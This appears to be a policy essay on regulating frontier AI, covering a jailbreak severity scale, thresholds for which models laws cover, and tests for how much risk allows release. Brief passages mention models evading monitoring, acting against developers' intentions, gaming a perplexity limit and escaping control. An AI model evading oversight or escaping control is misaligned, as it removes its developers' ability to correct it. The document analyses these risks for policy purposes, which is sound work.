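Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, the testing supports putting Fable 5 back on the market but makes the original suspension harder to explain.

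Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government. It would give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help. It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, let officials test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. It would also help develop a voluntary industry standard. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

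### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Companies and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic explains, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

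- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. It scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
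- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or if it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

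Two hypothetical jailbreaks are both short prompts that were posted on a public forum and work on the first try. The first gets a model to point out common programming mistakes that free scanning tools already find. The second gets it to plan and carry out attacks on many kinds of well-defended networks, faster than any expert could with existing tools.

| Axis | Jailbreak that finds common mistakes | Jailbreak that attacks defended networks |
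|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since free tools do the same | Highest |
| Breadth | Would be high, but scoring has stopped | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Would be high, but scoring has stopped | Highest |
| Discoverability | Would be highest, but scoring has stopped | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

A rule based only on whether someone had bypassed the safeguards would treat these two jailbreaks alike. The scale separates them entirely by what the attacker gains. If a researcher had reported the second jailbreak privately instead of posting it, its discoverability score would be zero and its provisional level might be lower, but the model would be just as dangerous to anyone who worked out the technique.

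The Amazon finding would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other available models could do everything in the report. If the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials reportedly believed, it would score near the top for capability gain. The scale cannot settle that disagreement, but using it would have shown both sides that they first needed to check whether the bypass added abilities that other available models lacked.

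A jailbreak's score also depends on when someone assesses it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before that date would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it could not be used to rate a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon. It also does not define which level would justify a government suspending a model. Anthropic committed to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but that commitment covers only its own response.

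Outside researchers need a way to report jailbreaks before anyone can score them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praised Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 because researchers can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement and can warn other affected companies. But the programme does not pay researchers, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

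*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Five months after the Fable 5 dispute, the system was still a proposal, and no government had adopted such a scale for deciding whether to suspend a model.

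### Export controls as a release test

The government kept the option of using export controls again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary review process. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

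Under a licence requirement, a given user either needs a licence or doesn't. The government can exempt particular users, as it did for Mythos 5, but the requirement does not distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a critical one. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them. Developers would then know which models the rules could cover, but not how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. The June letter to Anthropic contained neither piece of information.

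## Which models should the law cover?

Before June 2026, no published rule indicated that Anthropic might need a licence to offer Fable 5. With a coverage threshold, developers can tell in advance that they might need one. Legislators can base the threshold on how much computing went into a model, the size of the company behind it, or what the model can do.

### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before building anything, because it depends on two design choices. For language models the usual estimate is:

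training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The two models would perform almost identically, and the developer of the larger one could get below the threshold by training on 8% less data.

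The number of parameters alone can be misleading, because many large models use only some of them for each token. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as training a 100-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters on the same data.

Lawmakers chose round-number thresholds close to the training compute of the most advanced models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ covered it and few others. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶, which was more than any known model had used and would apply to the next generation. President Trump revoked the order, but state laws still use that threshold.

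The lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, no longer covers only a handful of models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. No reliable public count exists for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute may have been too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his comments in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

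Because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as one commenter pointed out under backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The higher threshold might therefore still cover the models that worry governments most, while missing others that are nearly as capable.

When Anthropic supported California's S.B. 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models fall between the two thresholds.

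### What a compute count misses

Training compute predicts a model's ability only while the amount needed to reach a given level stays roughly constant. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects faster gains as AI takes on more of the research. If the compute needed to build a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold.

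A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and many of their models will be well behind the frontier. The threshold can therefore cover more ordinary models each year while missing efficient models trained with less compute.

Developers can also use less training compute on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, raises a similar problem. Unless the law also counts the large model's training, the small model's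 total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

A training total doesn't include the computing a model does during use. A developer can let a model reason at length before it answers, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 1,000 such answers to one question take about 2 × 10¹⁷. That is tiny compared with the computing used in training, so a user with one important question can easily pay for it.

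In Ansari's example, a model that answers in one pass would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain an ability, while one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly might need only 10²⁴. The ratio is illustrative, but it is large enough that a model trained with less compute than both legal thresholds could match one trained with more than both. Software that gives a model tools and long-term memory can also extend its abilities, and the company that adds it may not be the one that trained the model.

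Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but answer that the number is only a first filter. Ansari likewise calls compute a useful "pre-screen" that cannot govern what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing S.B. 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises governments to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the number.

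The reply works well against the complaint that a compute filter covers harmless models, since those can be exempted after a closer review. It is much weaker against the complaint that the filter misses dangerous models, because the models it misses never get that review.

### The size of the company

A law can instead cover companies above a certain revenue or research budget. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. They argued that rules should apply to large frontier developers regardless of each model's properties. A company's spending on AI research changes less abruptly than the methods used to build models, and a high spending threshold exempts startups and universities.

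Regulating the company also suits dangers that do not come from a single finished product, such as a developer guarding its weights badly, using an untested model internally, or ignoring warnings from its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues (2026), including Ball and Ramakrishnan, warn that an auditor who examines one model in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the company, and that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public.

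A regulator can find a company's revenue and research spending in its accounts, but only after the period they cover. A revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but also a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving software and never builds a general-purpose model. A conglomerate could dispute how much of its advertising income comes from AI. A developer could move its research into a separate company, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together.

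Other gaps are harder to fix. A small team can fine-tune a powerful open-weight model, distil a leading one cheaply, or run stolen weights. A foreign developer may not publish accounts that a regulator can check. Size limits rest on the assumption that only rich companies can build dangerous models. That is fair for the first developer to reach a new level of ability, but it becomes less accurate as the cost of catching up falls.

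Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. It suits harms that grow with a product's reach, but developers know the number only after release. It would also exempt Mythos 5, which only a few organisations are allowed to use because it is so capable.

### What the model can do

Capability is closest to what the law is meant to regulate. A general index measures it by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. A dangerous-capability test measures something specific, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. The index makes models easier to compare, but a model can score highly because it is good at mathematics and still be of little use to someone making a weapon. The dangerous-capability test avoids this problem but detects only the dangers its designers thought of.

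Both kinds of test require a finished or nearly finished model. Testing is also one of the main duties the law imposes on developers it covers, so if coverage itself depends on test results, a developer can avoid the law by never testing. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants a low score can give the model little time to reason or leave out useful tools.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as a general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best in the field. Legislators would never have to update this definition, because it moves with the field. However, it depends on a model's rank, and a model's danger does not. A model that can design a pandemic pathogen would drop out of coverage once it fell more than a year behind, even though its abilities had not changed, and perhaps just as many smaller companies became able to build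 one like it. The regulator would also need to know what the state of the art is, which is difficult because some of the strongest models are never released.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It describes how well a model has learned to predict text during pretraining, the early stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that most of modern AI uses abilities that come from this simple process, so developers should track it closely. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors.

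Researchers measure perplexity by giving a model text it has not seen and recording the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that came next. The average of −ln p over all tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

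Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up.

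These are industry limits on development, but a law could use the same measure to decide which models to cover. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better training methods even when the number of operations stays the same. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

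Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results.

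*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

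A law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would apply to GPT-4.5 but exempt o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum.

The gap also appears outside the two companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined open-weight models that reason before answering. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a perplexity threshold would miss about half of the field's progress.

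Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily evade the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but the three researchers expect subtler versions, and they doubt anyone could always tell gaming from an ordinary change of method.

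Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give the word "regulation" a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks far more advanced because its loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put them closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

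Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is much stronger against a cap than against a coverage threshold. A ban on better pretraining gives a company a stronger reason to change how it builds models than a round of tests does, although a company facing tests might still adjust its loss if doing so had no drawbacks.

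Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because they cannot otherwise check figures for unreleased models. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), similarly wants monitoring and AI's share of the work to get as much attention as the usual performance scores.

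Both chief scientists work for companies that any such limit would bind, so each has reason to prefer a measure that suits his company's models. But Kaplan's main objection relies on losses that OpenAI published, and Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's concerns but would still welcome a perplexity limit as a starting point that companies could improve. The evidence supports treating low perplexity as one reason for the law to cover a model, but never exempting a model because its perplexity is high.

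### Combining the criteria

Developers can check the criteria in stages, by estimating compute before training, measuring perplexity during pretraining and testing capability afterwards. The company's annual accounts provide a separate check.

How a law combines its conditions matters as much as the thresholds it sets. Requiring a developer to meet every condition makes coverage narrow, since missing any one exempts the developer, while requiring only one makes coverage broad. Anthropic's proposal mixes the two approaches, requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Five invented companies illustrate the effect of this combination.

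| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 8 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| New laboratory with no product | 3 × 10²⁵ | None | $1.5 billion | Yes, because of its spending |
| Carmaker with driving software | 10²⁴ | $800 million | $2 billion | No, because its training runs are small |
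| Mid-sized AI company | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $600 million | No, because the company is too small |
| Startup that distils a leading model | 5 × 10²³ | $5 million | $20 million | No on both counts |

The rule correctly excludes the carmaker and includes the laboratory that a revenue test alone would miss. But it also exempts the last two developers, however dangerous their models are. A legislature could fix this by letting the regulator add a developer when there is credible evidence that its model has a dangerous ability. Most small companies would still have no duties under the law, but neither small size nor a low FLOP total would guarantee a permanent exemption.

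The law can use an imprecise threshold if the companies it covers mostly just have to test their models. Suppose it covers 20 companies, and only four have a model that could cause a catastrophe. If each company must spend $2 million on tests, the other 16 spend $32 million unnecessarily, which is little compared with the budgets of companies this large. If each must instead wait six months for a licence, the law delays 16 products that pose no such risk.

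That tolerance applies only to companies the law covers unnecessarily. If the law misses a dangerous model, light duties don't help, because nobody has to test that model. It makes sense to set the line low when the duties are light, and to reserve heavier duties for developers that meet a stricter condition. Bommasani and colleagues recommend fitting each threshold to its purpose, whether that is disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to audits, with a basic level for frontier AI in general and a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

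## How much remaining risk makes a model too dangerous to release?

Once a law covers a developer, the regulator has to decide which models the developer may release. No capable model is free of risk, so the release test needs a limit on acceptable risk. Policy proposals contain four basic kinds of test, which measure different things, so the same model can pass one and fail another.

| Release test | What the regulator measures | Invented example of a rule |
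|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | What the model can do with its safeguards removed | Block any model that can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon |
| Capability plus safeguards | How well the developer has protected a model with that ability | Allow the model if specialists need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak |
| Absolute risk threshold | How likely a harm of a given size is, with safeguards in place | Block any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths |
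| Marginal risk | How much the model adds to the risk that already exists | Allow the model if it raises the chance of such an attack by less than 10% |

### Capability alone

A capability test blocks any model with a named ability, however well the developer protects it. The best argument for it is that safeguards are unreliable, as UK AISI showed by finding universal jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't get such a model approved by adding a weak classifier.

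Some experts accept this argument for the most extreme cases. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford brought together people from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems into risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the results, notes that attackers can currently remove or get around a model's protections, so an extremely capable system may pose an unacceptable risk whatever safeguards it has. It advises developers not to deploy such a system unless they can harden the protections.

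The main weakness of the test is that it measures what a model can do rather than the harm it is likely to cause. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might attempt an attack. A ban on models that can find serious software flaws would keep them from criminals, but also from the people who repair hospital networks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly objects that existing thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but give little guidance on who may obtain the capability.

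A capability test can also miss dangerous models. Caputo and colleagues point out that test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may draw out more. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that does badly on most biology questions might still be excellent at a single dangerous task.

### Capability plus safeguards

Most large developers use a two-step version of this test in their own safety policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). They first check whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they may deploy it only after judging that the safeguards have made it safe enough.

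This approach lets the public use a capable model and gives the developer a reason to protect it well. It also avoids spending money on safeguards against dangers that no model yet poses.

A "safe enough" standard is weak because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The Forum quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" and Amazon's that they "appropriately mitigate" it, but neither sets a limit. Requiring that safeguards take experts at least 100 hours to break is clearer, but it doesn't account for how much harm the model could do. Two models that each take 100 hours to break would both pass, even if one helps write fraudulent emails and the other helps design a pathogen. The standard has to be stricter for more dangerous models, so whoever sets it needs some idea of the risk.

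Caputo and colleagues describe two ways for a regulator to connect safeguards to risk. It could require particular safeguards for each tier, regardless of cost, which might make sense for protecting model weights from theft. Or it could set a risk budget and let the developer choose how to stay within it. Suppose the budget allows a 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe and an unprotected model poses a 0.05% chance. If a classifier halves the risk to 0.025% and identity checks remove two-thirds of what is left, the risk falls to about 0.008%, which is within the budget.

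The budget rewards developers for finding cheaper and better protections. Fixed requirements may be preferable while nobody can measure well how much protections reduce risk. A developer that overestimated how well its classifier works in the example could appear to stay within the budget while exceeding it. Fixed requirements may also be preferable if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance safety against cost.

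### A limit on the risk itself

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with compute and capability thresholds. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

A risk threshold has to specify a probability as well as an amount of harm. Suppose a law lets a regulator block any model that "could" cause an accident with 50 deaths. If one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an accident each year and another has a 1 in 10 million chance, the law treats them alike, even though the first is a million times more likely to cause one. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would block the first model and allow the second.

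OpenAI's policy defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this definition only partial credit because it was vague about the number of people and OpenAI had not explicitly linked it to its capability thresholds. The reviewers wanted companies to state the most risk they would accept, ideally as both a probability and a severity.

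The strongest argument for a risk threshold is that it openly addresses what the public cares about. A regulator can compare a biological danger with a cyber danger on one scale, and voters can object if the limit is too high. The main weakness is that risk estimates are unreliable, because they depend on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack and how much the model will help them. A developer that wants its model to pass can choose low guesses.

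Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. Estimates of risk should inform a release decision without determining it. A simplified calculation shows how this could work:

added risk per year ≈ attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × gain in the chance of success

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an attack succeeds because of a model's help. Suppose also that experts expect five groups a year to try using the model, each with a 2% chance of getting past its safeguards. That is 5 × 0.02, or 0.1 assisted attempts a year. To stay within the limit, the model's help must raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

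The experts then estimate which abilities would help that much. Perhaps a model that summarises textbooks adds 0.01 percentage points, while one that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed adds a full point. The capability threshold belongs between the two. Developers can then test for the second ability instead of estimating the risk again for each release.

The right capability threshold depends on the safeguards. If the developer improved them until each group had only a 0.2% chance of getting through, the model could add a full percentage point and still just meet the limit. The calculation makes such assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the number of attackers without rejecting the whole method.

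### One large accident or many small ones

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death a year.

| Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one such event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | About 10% |
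| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | About 0.1% |

A regulator that cares only about expected deaths would treat these three products alike. Many regulators are stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch limit for nuclear plants under which the permitted chance of an accident falls faster than the number of deaths rises. Such a rule might require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If the rule allowed at most one certain death a year, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people could be no higher than 1 in 100 million. The chance for the product in the last row is 10,000 times higher than that.

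The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has given mixed guidance on whether accidents that kill many people at once should get extra weight. *COMAH Safety Reports*, which concerns sites that store dangerous chemicals, quotes a policy that judgments about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and preferred expected deaths as the guide.

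One argument for counting every death equally is that a regulator too focused on catastrophes could spend money that would save more lives elsewhere. But the argument for giving extra weight to deaths in catastrophes is stronger for AI than for many products. A disaster that kills 10,000 people can overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that 10,000 separate deaths over many years do not, and some of the disasters that worry AI researchers could spread or be irreversible. Regulators can also notice small, frequent harms in time to respond, whereas the product in the last row of the table would probably have a perfect safety record for decades, however dangerous it was.

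### Comparing a model with what already exists

Under a marginal-risk test, a developer may release a model if it adds little to what people can already do. The test is appealing because blocking a model can prevent only the harm that the model would add. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability with confidence, but researchers can still compare two models meaningfully.

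Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill 10, a 5% rise means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year but only one more shark attack death every two years.

The test's main weakness is that its baseline can rise. Suppose AI-assisted attacks cause 100 expected deaths a year, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the current risk. The risk added by each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

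| Release | Expected deaths per year after it | Deaths this release added |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | – |
| First | 110 | 10 |
| Second | 121 | 11 |
| Fifth | 161 | 15 |
| Tenth | 259 | 24 |

If each release raises the total risk by 10%, the most the rule allows, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), even though each one passes the test. The tenth release adds more than twice as many deaths as the first. An absolute limit of ten added deaths per release would slow this growth, but ten releases would still raise the total from 100 deaths to 200.

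Measuring every release against the original 100 deaths would stop the drift. The first model would pass, and the second would fail because it brings the total to 121. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used, and they warn that under a post-AI baseline each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

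The Frontier Model Forum calls this drift "risk creep", but it also gives reasons against a fixed baseline. Other threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes less realistic every year. A fixed limit could also hold back a careful developer while rivals with weaker safeguards carry on. In the example, the second developer fails partly because the first has used up the allowance.

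The fixed baseline is still the better choice for a law because it lets the regulator lower everyone's risk instead of blocking whoever comes last. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to use such a baseline in practice, first estimating each danger without language models from historical records and expert judgement, then calculating what the models add. The paper notes that this works differently for loss of control, which has no baseline because the danger did not exist before AI.

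### When equal models are already available

Developers often reply that blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another that is just as good. Anthropic made a version of this argument about the flaws and exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5. If attackers do have such an alternative, blocking the model seriously disrupts legitimate users' work but barely hinders attackers.

Williams and colleagues examined when this reply holds. For misuse, it holds only if attackers know that the other model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since two models with different strengths may enable an attack that neither could support alone. And if a criminal knows only the most famous model, weakening its safeguards creates a new danger even though a less known rival is already unsafe.

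The reply is more clearly wrong for harms that grow with the number of users. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, releasing a second that does the same exposes more people to it. The reply is also wrong for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

A developer may also misjudge its rivals. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and don't publish all their safeguards. A company under competitive pressure can easily conclude that a rival's model is more capable and less protected than it is.

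Even accurate comparisons can produce a bad result when every company makes them. In a reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that attacks the concept of marginal risk, a reader imagines three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Those contributions add up to 9.6 points, which leaves almost 90 points of risk that no developer accounts for.

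Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

The reply therefore works better as an excuse for a single company than as an objection to law. A company can't make its rivals improve their safeguards, but a regulator can apply the same limit to every developer within its reach. If two hosted models pose the same unacceptable risk, the regulator can restrict both. The reply keeps its full force only when the alternative is beyond the regulator's control, such as a foreign service or weights that people have already downloaded. Even so, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*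 (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm. Including them would let developers release models as dangerous as the worst already on the market.

### Counting the benefits

None of the four tests directly considers what people lose when a regulator blocks a model. A simple rule adds this:

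block the model if probability × harm > benefit lost

Suppose a model might contribute to a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage, and delaying its release until the developer improves the safeguards would cost $200 million in lost benefits. Delay is worth the cost if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points ($200 million ÷ $100 billion). A reduction of 1 percentage point would avoid $1 billion in expected damage, which justifies the delay. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points would avoid only $10 million, so the regulator should allow the release.

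The probability in this rule is the amount by which blocking the model reduces the chance of the attack. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of contributing to the attack, but half of that chance would remain if the model were blocked, because attackers could use another one. Blocking it lowers the chance of the attack by only 0.15 percentage points, which is below the break-even point. A regulator that used the full 0.3% would block the model by mistake. But a regulator that examined both models together might find that restricting both was worthwhile.

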